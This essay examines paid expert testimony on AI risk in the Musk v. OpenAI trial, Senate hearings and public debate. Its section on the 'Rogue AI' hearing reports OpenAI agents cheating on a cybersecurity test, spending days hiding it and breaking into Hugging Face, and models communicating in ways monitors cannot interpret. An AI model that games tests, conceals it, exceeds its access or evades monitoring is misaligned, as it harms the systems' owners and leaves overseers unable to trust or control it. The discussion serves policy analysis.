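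He said more about the race to build AGI, testifying that the first companies to succeed could come to control most of the world's economic activity and that stakes that large might make safety "a secondary consideration". He called the question of how to make AI systems safe "an unsolved scientific problem". His forecast about economic control is about as speculative as one about jobs, but it fell within his opinion on incentives, which the judge had admitted in March.

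On cross-examination, a lawyer suggested to Russell that Tesla was also trying to develop AGI and asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he did not know whether Tesla was doing so, but that if it was, "then, yes", according to Local News Matters. Before the trial, Musk had tried to keep out evidence about xAI's business. Gonzalez Rogers mostly refused because Musk's credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue", but she would not allow a side trial about xAI's corporate documents.

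Russell's answer was a small statement against interest, because it hurt the side paying him. It is only weak evidence of his honesty, since denying that Musk responds to the same incentives as everyone else would have damaged Russell more.

The larger weakness was that Russell had not studied OpenAI. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that his testimony could make the AGI race sound dangerous without showing that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment. Other witnesses had to connect safety to the company's conduct, and most of them had a stake of their own.

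| Witness | Interest or connection | What jurors heard about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, plaintiff | Owns a competitor of OpenAI | AI could kill everyone |
| Stuart Russell, AI expert | Paid by Musk's side | The race to AGI may put safety second |
| David Schizer, nonprofit-law expert | Paid by Musk's side | A board should not tolerate the release of a model without a safety review |
| Rosie Campbell, former OpenAI safety employee | Left after learning that OpenAI would dissolve her team | The company had become more focused on products |
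| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist | Holds OpenAI shares | The company is deeply committed to safety |

Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, came closest to linking safety to a breach. He assumed, as experts may, that Musk's lawyers would prove their claim that Altman released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and told others it did not need one. He said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Microsoft's lawyer attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to say what a nonprofit's board must do. He was right about that, but whether the model should have had a review is a question for someone like Russell or Campbell.

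### Fees and other interests

Reports differ on Russell's fee. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* gives $5,000 an hour. Slashdot's *OpenAI President Discloses His Stake In the Company Is Worth $30 Billion* quotes a Business Insider report that gives the same rate for 40 hours of preparation and a usual range of $500 to $1,000 an hour for experts in prominent cases. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, a repost from The Verge's live blog, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that. Musk's side therefore paid either $200,000 or $160,000 for those 40 hours.

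Business Insider called the fee the most memorable part of Russell's testimony, so jurors evidently heard about it from him. The accounts do not identify which side's lawyer raised it, which would be useful to know because lawyers sometimes ask their own expert about pay first to make it sound less like an accusation.

Schizer charged $1,500 an hour, the same as for consulting, and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 so far, Piedmont Exedra reports. That implies 200 to 250 hours of work. Although his hourly rate was less than half of Russell's, he had earned more than Russell did for his first 40 hours. A juror comparing hourly fees could easily have misjudged which expert had more money at stake. Schizer had never testified as an expert before, so he had no record of favouring one side and no reputation among lawyers to protect.

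There is also little reason to think the fee changed Russell's opinions. He had long argued for closer oversight of AI companies, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Musk's lawyers could predict roughly what he would say before they hired him. Russell thus resembles Posner's sincere economist, and jurors could learn little from the mere fact that Musk's side had found an eminent scientist who worried about AI.

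The experts who testified for OpenAI against Schizer were Daniel Hemel, John Coates and Louis Dudney, according to Local News Matters. Musk had asked the judge to keep out repetitive testimony from Hemel, Coates and Peter Frumkin, but she ruled that neither side could dictate how the other used its time. Hemel, a tax lawyer, had found that 92 percent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer was repeatedly wrong. Dudney, a forensic accountant, had traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI spent them on its mission.

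Lawyers also challenged the experts over their pay. AIChief's *NYU law prof David Hemel takes expert witness stand* gives Hemel's rate as $1,750 an hour. Lopatto (2026), also reporting live from the trial, says that Coates's cross-examination focused on his pay. She adds that he had worked on several cases involving Twitter, including Musk's attempt to get out of buying it. OpenAI's lawyers had also acted against Musk in that dispute. Jurors would have learned more from knowing which side had hired Coates in each case than from knowing his rate.

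None of the three defence experts dealt with AI risk, so none answered Russell on his own subject. The lack of a reply is only weak evidence that he was right, because OpenAI had little reason to look for a critic. Its founders had created the company partly because they thought AI was dangerous, and its lawyers only needed to show that Russell's warnings did not prove a breach.

The people with by far the largest financial interests were not retained experts. Achiam, who has a doctorate in AI from Berkeley and works on the technology's future safety, told jurors that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety. He then agreed that his equity in the company had been worth more than $10 million, at least fifty times what Russell earned for his 40 hours. Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion.

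### The verdict, and some predictions

On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for only two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

Whether Musk had sued within the time limit depended on what he had known and when. Microsoft's lawyer had shown jurors a post from September 2020, more than three years before the suit, in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. In closing arguments, both sides told jurors that the case depended on whether they believed Altman or Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). A juror who believed everything Russell said and one who dismissed him as a hired gun could both have voted for this verdict, so it doesn't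 show how jurors weighed his testimony.

The mock-jury experiments allow some predictions, though nobody has tested them on this jury. Russell was eminent and charged four to ten times the usual rate, and mock jurors in the hired-gun experiments were less inclined to believe experts who combined eminence with high pay. But this happened when they could not follow the testimony, and the reported parts of Russell's were plain. The best guess is that his fee annoyed some jurors and did limited damage to his credibility. It probably did more damage than an ordinary fee would have, because jurors could compare it with the rates of Schizer and Hemel, who earned less than half as much an hour.

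Schizer probably lost more credibility with jurors than Russell did. Opposing experts made jurors in Levett and Kovera's study doubt even good research, and Schizer faced three such experts while Russell faced none. Jurors who already worried about AI were also probably quicker to accept Russell as an authority, if they resembled the readers in Kahan's experiment. Researchers could test the effect of the fee by giving mock jurors the same summary of Russell's testimony and varying only his rate.

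### A suit to stop frontier development

A case filed on 12 November 2026 may come closer to the trial that Gonzalez Rogers imagined. Nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

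A judge would probably decide such a case. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges, not juries, try claims under the state's unfair competition law. In federal court, the constitutional right to a jury does not normally cover a lawsuit that seeks only an injunction, though the judge could use an advisory jury, as the judge in Oakland did.

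The evidence rules work differently when a judge decides a case alone. Rule 403 and its California equivalent protect jurors from prejudice, but judges sitting without a jury tend to admit doubtful expert testimony and give it less weight later. They may be overestimating their ability to discount it. Chao and colleagues describe mock jurors who wrongly denied that a prejudicial article would affect them, and there is no obvious reason a law degree would keep a judge from being frightened by a forecast of extinction.

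The nonprofits would need several kinds of expert. California law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the practice they complain about, so the nonprofits may first need an accountant to prove a loss. Engineers and safety researchers would have to show what the companies' models can do, how well the safeguards work and what could go wrong with more capable models. California courts have used different tests of unfairness in consumer cases, and a common one weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. Under that test, economists would have to estimate what the public would lose if development stopped.

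Estimates of catastrophe would then matter directly, unlike in Musk's case. The nonprofits could not easily prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not, since even the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance well below half. They could argue instead that a small chance of an enormous harm is itself a harm to weigh against the benefits. A judge who accepted this would still have to choose between that group's estimate and the sceptics', which was more than a hundred times lower. Both sides would probably have eminent paid experts. An independent expert appointed by the court might be most useful in this kind of dispute, but also hardest to find.

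The leaders' warnings would be easier to use than Russell's borrowed estimates. Courts generally do not exclude a party's own statements as hearsay when its opponent offers them, so the nonprofits could present what a defendant's chief executive had said about extinction without calling an expert to repeat it. The companies would then have to explain why the judge should not act on the warning. They might say that it described a distant risk, or one that their own safety work would reduce. The warning would also be weaker evidence if the company stood to gain by giving it.

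Even strong proof of danger might not justify the order the nonprofits want, because developers in other countries could carry on while the five companies halted. eWEEK cites a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND that modelled the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by accelerating, whatever the others do, until they find a way to coordinate. The companies could hire experts to argue that an injunction would only change who builds the dangerous systems. The nonprofits would need their own experts to show that delaying the leading developers would still reduce the risk.

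If the judge decides the case after trial, he or she will probably have to explain the decision in writing, including which experts were convincing and why. The Oakland jurors did not have to give reasons for their decision.

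## Paid experts on AI risk in legislative hearings

The judge in *Musk v. OpenAI* decided that jurors should not hear an expert on human extinction. Congressional hearings have no judge to screen experts. A committee can invite any expert it likes, and the expert may forecast a catastrophe without first showing that the method is sound. Members have a few minutes each for questions, and some have already announced the bill they want to pass. But legislators can ask an aide to find out who pays the witness, while jurors may not do their own research during a trial.

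### From invitation to printed record

On 30 September 2026, a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Andy Kim of New Jersey was its senior Democrat. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code.

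The chair has the main say over who testifies at a hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, explains that other members of the majority may suggest witnesses but the chair decides. Since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but it often accepts less. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) notes that some House committees consider the right fulfilled if the chair lets the minority call a single witness.

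Hawley invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said the invitation arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. A committee can subpoena a witness who refuses, but Altman did not appear. His absence is weak evidence that he had something to hide. If chief executives with damaging facts to conceal would decline such an invitation 90 percent of the time, and those without would decline 70 percent of the time, a senator who thought it 50 percent likely that Altman was hiding something should raise that estimate to only 56 percent.

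OpenAI also said it had held dozens of meetings in recent weeks with members of both parties. The day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had met AI executives behind closed doors. OpenAI, which had the most information about the incident, was therefore talking to lawmakers, but in meetings where nobody was under oath and critics could not respond.

The five people who did testify took the oath together and sat on one panel. The committee posted each witness's written statement online. Senate committees generally require these statements a day ahead, and House rules limit spoken testimony to a brief summary. Neither chamber has a rule like Rule 702. In the House, the committee judges whether testimony is pertinent, and the main protection against harmful evidence is a closed session when testimony might defame, degrade or incriminate someone.

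Members of Congress have little time to question witnesses. The House rule gives each member five minutes, and Senate committees usually set a similar limit. A member who divides five minutes evenly among five witnesses has one minute for each, including the answer. In Musk's case against OpenAI, by comparison, Stuart Russell spent up to 30 minutes answering questions from Musk's side before OpenAI's lawyers began. House committees can vote to give selected members or staff up to an hour for extended questioning, which would come closer to a cross-examination.

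Members can send written questions after a hearing, and the answers sometimes contain the technical detail. Anthropic (2025) used its written answers after a June 2025 House hearing to describe its agreement to let a federal testing centre examine its models. Companies have time to make written answers precise, but their lawyers also have time to word them carefully, and the member cannot interrupt. The printed record comes much later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Enter the Dragon* (2026), the record of a hearing on lawsuits against energy companies, came out more than six months after the hearing. Staff who need to check what a witness said before a vote usually have to rely on the video and the written statements.

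### What witnesses must disclose

The House's Truth in Testimony rule applies to anyone who testifies in a nongovernmental capacity. The version for the 2025–26 Congress requires these witnesses to submit a curriculum vitae and disclose certain payments and positions. Witnesses must disclose only payments from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing.

| Interest | Must a House witness disclose it? |
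|---|---|
| Federal grant or contract, to the witness or the organisation represented | Yes, with amount and source |
| Payment, grant or contract from a foreign government | Yes, with amount and country |
| Post as director, officer or adviser of an interested organisation | Yes, the post but not the pay |
| Salary from a private employer | No, though the curriculum vitae normally names the employer |
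| Shares or options in an AI company | No |
| Grant from a private foundation or donor | No |
| Consulting fee from an AI company | No |

The rule leaves out nearly all the payments that matter most in disputes about AI. A professor with a $50,000 federal grant for AI research must report it, while an engineer with $10 million of shares in an AI developer does not have to report them. If an evaluation group had contracts with both the British government and OpenAI, its president would have to disclose only the British contract.

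Enforcement is weak as well. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the Project On Government Oversight, examined an earlier version of the rule and found that witnesses decided for themselves which payments were related to the hearing, and that each committee was responsible for checking compliance. The current version still covers only related payments. A violation can hold up a bill on the House floor only if a committee member objected in time during the committee's proceedings.

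The Senate has no chamber-wide disclosure rule for witnesses, so what the public learns depends on the committee and the witness. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, told senators that she led a research centre at Georgetown University and had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Her board service is relevant because she was a member when the board briefly dismissed Altman, but these details leave out the $55 million Open Philanthropy grant that launched the centre in 2019.

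An accurate voluntary disclosure can still be uninformative to a lay reader. Meserole (2026), testifying for the Frontier Model Forum, stated in a footnote that the forum "is registered as a 501(c)6" and has a policy against lobbying. Section 501(c)(6) of the tax code covers business leagues and trade associations. A member of Congress who didn't know that could easily take the footnote as a sign of independence.

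A committee could ask every witness to disclose private funding, shares and any contract with a company under discussion, and then let staff judge what the disclosures mean. Better disclosure forms would not settle how much to believe a witness, because people in experiments react unpredictably to disclosure.

### Who testifies

The best evidence on witnesses comes from the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, who assembled data on 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 with 755,540 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses. Companies, trade associations and farm groups supplied 17 percent, and universities and think tanks together supplied 8.5 percent.

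Committees choose witnesses according to the purpose of the hearing. When there is no bill, they invite more people from universities, think tanks and federal agencies, whose testimony tends to contain more analysis. When there is a bill, they turn to unions, trade associations and membership groups, partly to build a case for it. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) makes the general point that legislators choose witnesses who fit their goals. Committees also call fewer federal officials and more outside researchers when the president is not from the party that controls the committee.

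A committee chair can shop for experts almost without limit, so a member learns next to nothing from the mere fact that a distinguished witness supports the chair's view. The witness's knowledge of a particular system or incident may still be valuable.

In 1995 Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it fairly neutral advice on new technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own information then heard from drastically fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than using outside scientists to replace the lost advice. A likely reason is that it takes some expertise to know which expert to invite and what to ask. If so, a committee with few technical staff is at a disadvantage on AI both when it chooses witnesses and when it questions them.

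Legislators may not be looking for information, even from invited researchers. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, measures how far legislators used their questions to analyse a subject or to grandstand. Both parties grandstanded more towards witnesses from universities and, especially, think tanks, and more on polarised issues. Republicans did so more than Democrats and engaged less analytically, particularly with university scholars. The transcripts end in 2018, before AI risk was a regular subject, and the parties' divisions over AI don't closely match the older ones.

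### Whether testimony moves legislators

Brown School's *Legislative Decision-Making can be Influenced by Testimony* describes a 2012 survey of 862 state legislators in which most called testimony influential, but only 6 percent said it changed how they voted. More often, it made them aware of an issue or led them to look into it. They gave the most credit to knowledgeable, credible presenters with unbiased information. These answers are self-reported, and few politicians would admit to preferring a biased witness.

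Field experiments give a firmer answer, though they come from state legislatures. The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and randomly varied whether they received information about a bill, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Random assignment matters because legislators who seek out a briefing may already favour the bill. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, reports that the effect of the information spread among legislators, because those short of time take cues from better-informed colleagues.

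A hearing that seems to persuade only two or three members may shift more votes than that, because other members may follow those colleagues. If a colleague they follow has believed an unreliable expert, the mistake can spread in the same way.

Who delivers the information also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments between 2016 and 2018 in two state legislatures, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced lawmakers more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This is consistent with the effect of blinded experts on mock jurors, because the staffer had no client. It suggests that Congress might learn more about AI from a few well-informed staff members than from another panel of advocates. However, members of Congress have far larger staffs than most state legislators, so one more briefing may influence them less.

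In a national survey, local and state policymakers who read established expert findings on three disputed policies shifted their views towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. This is more encouraging than Kahan's experiment with résumés. But the survey used settled findings, and a senator who hears about AI catastrophe has no agreed finding to move towards.

### Five witnesses on rogue agents

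The September hearing began with a case described by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Liu (2026) reports his account in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. According to Painter, the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, and the break-in grew out of that effort.

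Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told the senators that he saw about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, and that swarms of agents could then be hundreds of times larger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Senators cannot check either forecast the way Painter's numbers could be checked against a company's logs.

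Each witness also asked Congress for something, and several of the requests were close to the employer's own work.

| Witness | Where the employer's money comes from | Main requests | Overlap with the employer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter, METR | Donations | More public disclosure of models' abilities and of incidents | METR needs such information for its evaluations |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Began on philanthropic grants; also offers a commercial product | Required evaluations inside companies, stronger monitoring, readable model reasoning | Apollo evaluates models and offers a monitoring tool |
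| Paul Ohm, Georgetown law school | Tuition, gifts and grants to the university | Strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for serious harm by agents | Little beyond his academic subject |
| Kurt Gaudette, Dragos | Sales of industrial cybersecurity | Better information-sharing laws and a clear federal contact during attacks | Dragos protects the kinds of systems he discussed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Donations and grants | More transparency, less computing power for automating AI research | The project publishes forecasts of that automation |

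METR's largest funder in its early years was the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of Apollo, which also works with AI developers. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) presented research that Apollo had carried out with OpenAI, whose agents the senators were discussing.

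The overlap between testimony and commercial interest is most visible in Hobbhahn's case. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) appears on a website that invites visitors to try Watcher, Apollo's monitoring tool, and links to an article on why companies need evaluators inside them. A law requiring such evaluations would create demand for Apollo's work. A senator should notice this, and could fairly ask which organisations would qualify as evaluators and who would pay them.

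The overlap between an evaluator's recommendation and its business interest doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong or insincere. People who think that AI companies need outside evaluators are the ones who start evaluation groups, so the belief may have produced the business. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a separate call for outside assessments of training runs, which is consistent with a standing view. But the overlap does make the recommendation weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator would recommend compulsory evaluation with probability 0.95 if it were needed and 0.8 if it were not. Hearing the recommendation should then raise a senator's belief in the need from 50 to 54 percent. Any further change should depend on the reasons the evaluator gives.

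Some of the most valuable testimony went against the witness's commercial interest. Liu reports that Gaudette told the senators about an attacker who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI guided the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. None worked, because the utility had replaced its default passwords, a precaution that costs almost nothing. Gaudette also said that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, not necessarily inventing new kinds. He added that many smaller utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, which is closer to a sales pitch but may well be true.

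Hobbhahn made a similar admission. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, because researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before. Asked how anyone could monitor such systems, he said that researchers had no reliable solution, and that training other models to translate would be "very brittle". This was awkward for Hobbhahn to say because he heads a company with a monitoring tool, but it was not entirely against his interests, since an unsolved problem also justifies more research.

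When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares for refusing. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. No rule in either chamber would have required him to disclose whether he still owned any. If he did, his proposal that companies cut the fraction of computing power they use for AI research from around half to perhaps 10 percent could reduce the value of his shares.

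Witnesses could also depend on a company for access. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. An evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it accepts no fee. That would tend to soften METR's account, which makes Painter's description of agents cheating and covering their tracks more credible. OpenAI rejected a lawsuit over the break-in as meritless but acknowledged that the incident was serious, and a senator can safely rely on that point of agreement.

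The panel was weaker as a whole than its members were individually. None of the five witnesses had come to argue that the danger was small, and Hawley and Kim, the subcommittee's two leaders, both wanted tougher rules. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, competition exposes hidden facts when the parties have opposing interests. Here neither leader had much reason to look for an optimist, and the obvious opponent had stayed away. The witnesses' agreement that AI agents were dangerous was therefore much weaker evidence than five independent opinions would have been. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for an even more one-sided event two weeks earlier, a one-hour briefing with three speakers worried about AI and nobody scheduled from the big developers.

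Members raised some disagreement themselves. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, stressed competition with China, and Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents run free. None of the five witnesses was there mainly as an expert on China, although views on how China would act may decide more votes than anything the witnesses said about agents.

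### "Rent-seeking"

A week before the hearing, several Republicans had explained why industry warnings did not impress them, partly in response to an insider who said that the technology he had worked on could destroy humanity within ten years. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". He thought the companies wanted government control that would lock in their dominance and keep out competitors.

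Rick Scott recalled that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked for regulation did not want competition. He added that nobody with a family should build something that would kill their family. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products.

This suspicion is reasonable, but how strong it should be depends on the rule the company wants. A licence that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. The large company could sincerely fear AI and still profit from the licence. Scott's experience as governor is also relevant evidence, because he had heard companies ask for rules in industries where nobody was predicting a global catastrophe.

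The same doubt exists on the left. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money could be the real reason for talk of a slowdown. A company losing money in a race would benefit from a rule that slows everyone down. If so, a call for a slowdown may not be a statement against interest.

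Rent-seeking explains why a company might warn of a danger that does not exist, but it is not evidence that the danger does not exist. If companies would give the warning equally often whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a senator should ignore the warning and keep whatever opinion the other evidence supports. A listener who notices the motive and ends up less worried than before the warning has made the opposite mistake from one who believes it uncritically.

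Cruz may not have made that mistake. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that about two weeks earlier he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. The two remarks are compatible, because a person can believe a danger is real and still distrust the companies that offer to write the rules. It is unclear from these remarks which guardrails he would accept, and as chairman he has a large say in which experts his committee hears on that question.

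Scott's point about families is hard to answer. Builders of advanced AI often reply that others would build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. Some may believe this, but someone justifying a lucrative job would say the same thing. By Scott's standard, the most believable insiders are those who stopped building it, such as Kokotajlo, who said he resigned partly because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Scott sat on the subcommittee that heard Kokotajlo, and Scott's reported remarks there were mainly about the Chinese Communist Party.

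Critics have extended the charge to nonprofits, which have no product to protect. In November 2025, the venture capitalist and Trump adviser David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires (Fortune, 2025). He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors. Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding shows that the money is concentrated, so agreement among those groups counts for less than their number suggests. But the concentration does not show that the donors invented the concern, since they may have sought out people who were already worried. Public distrust of AI also has more ordinary causes, such as fear for jobs and privacy.

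Other Republicans were more concerned than the senators who scoffed. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously, after Trump had dismissed the dangers as a "hoax". Reporters chose whom to quote in both stories, so neither measures opinion among Republicans in Congress.

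Hawley shares Cruz's distrust of large AI companies but draws a different conclusion. He had been among the first to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The day before the hearing, he announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the witnesses. Democrats at the hearing favoured compulsory standards. Kim said voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted a bill, written with Hawley, for a federal programme to test advanced AI.

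Of these proposals, liability is the least open to the charge of rent-seeking. Its cost rises with the damage a company does, so a careful newcomer would pay little, although a small firm may find insurance harder to buy. Legislators also have less need to know which forecaster is right, because nobody pays until harm has happened. Ohm told the senators that existing law might already cover some cases, which slightly weakens his argument for a new law.

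Kokotajlo offered a way to tell a real slowdown from a self-serving one. He noted that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had all endorsed "pacing" the most advanced AI but had not yet done it. If they meant it, he said, progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would slow. This is a better test than public statements, but outsiders can apply it only if they see the companies' internal data. Progress could also slow because the research had become harder.

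Liability cannot replace that kind of check. A court can order a developer to pay for a hospital's lost data or a bank's closed branches, but nobody could sue after the catastrophe that Kokotajlo fears. A senator who worries about that catastrophe has to decide beforehand which experts to believe.

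## Paid experts on AI risk in public debate

A senator who doubts an expert can ask a question and expect an answer, but a voter who comes across the same expert in a news story or podcast usually can't. No judge has checked the expert's method, no form lists the expert's funders, and no opponent has a right to reply. The audience also chooses whom to hear. A feed that shows people whatever they are likely to agree with in effect does their expert shopping for them, and they never see the experts it leaves out.

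Journalists also choose whom the public hears. In *Perceptions of AI*, a study for the media-analysis firm CARMA, Sanchis (2026) found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. In the study's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, chief executives were among the least trusted sources of information on AI and academics were the most trusted. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether the few powerful voices in the debate were representative.

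News stories normally give a quoted expert's job title but don't mention money. Funding is easier to trace in research papers, because many name their funders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compared papers by source of funding and found that those funded by the largest technology companies were more influential and more insular. Someone who treats citations as a sign of agreement among experts may therefore be counting citations between papers with the same sponsors as independent support.

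### Whom people say they trust

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, has the most direct survey evidence. In October 2025 the firm asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries how much they trusted various groups "to tell you the truth about generative AI". The table shows the percentage who gave each group at least six on a nine-point scale.

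| Group | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends and family | 71 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 88 |
| Someone like me | 68 | 68 | 62 | 78 | 87 |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
| My chief executive (employees only) | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| Chief executives in general | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |
| Government leaders | 24 | 28 | 29 | 38 | not asked |

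The question measures trustworthiness, not expertise. Friends and family rarely earn anything from AI, so it makes sense to consider them honest. But most of them learned about AI from somebody else, and an honest person who repeats a biased expert's claim passes on the bias. Americans also trusted their own chief executive almost twice as often as chief executives in general, even though that executive pays their wages.

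Scientists also did well in an American poll. Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults in May 2026 whom they trusted to make decisions about AI, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Independent scientists were trusted by 54 percent, the general public by 47 percent, state governments by 41 percent and Congress by 36 percent. Only 13 percent trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34 percent did not trust them at all. The word "independent" probably helped the scientists, but few of the people who know the most advanced models well are independent.

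Asked whose judgement on AI regulation they trusted more, 34 percent of adults chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose an AI company's chief executive, and 40 percent weren't sure. Among the 18 percent of adults who use AI several times a day, 44 percent chose the chief executive and 34 percent their member of Congress. This may be because heavy users know the products better, or because people who already like the companies use AI more.

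The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against unregulated development of advanced AI, commissioned a third poll, a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). When asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety, respondents favoured university researchers and international bodies. Researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists were also among the trusted sources. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reports that 69 percent named AI researchers or international bodies. That figure combines several answers, so it doesn't mean that 69 percent trust any one of these groups.

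One in five respondents trusted nobody, rising to 30 percent among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. Many of those with the most reason to want an expert therefore had none they trusted. People who knew least about what AI can already do trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers, and company executives and engineers about equally, so they seem to have given little weight to who pays each group.

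The sponsors of the two American polls have opposite reputations on regulation. The Washington AI Network released its results on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Build American AI, an industry advocacy group. Both poll sponsors still published results in which scientists did better than company leaders, so that finding is more reliable than any that only one of them reported.

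None of these polls asked about campaigners as a group. The closest category they included was researchers at nonprofits. Respondents may think of these researchers as neutral even when one donor funds most of their work.

Americans have little trust in the institutions that might settle questions about AI risk for them. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults found that 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an international comparison in which Americans had the lowest trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31 percent against an average of 54 percent.

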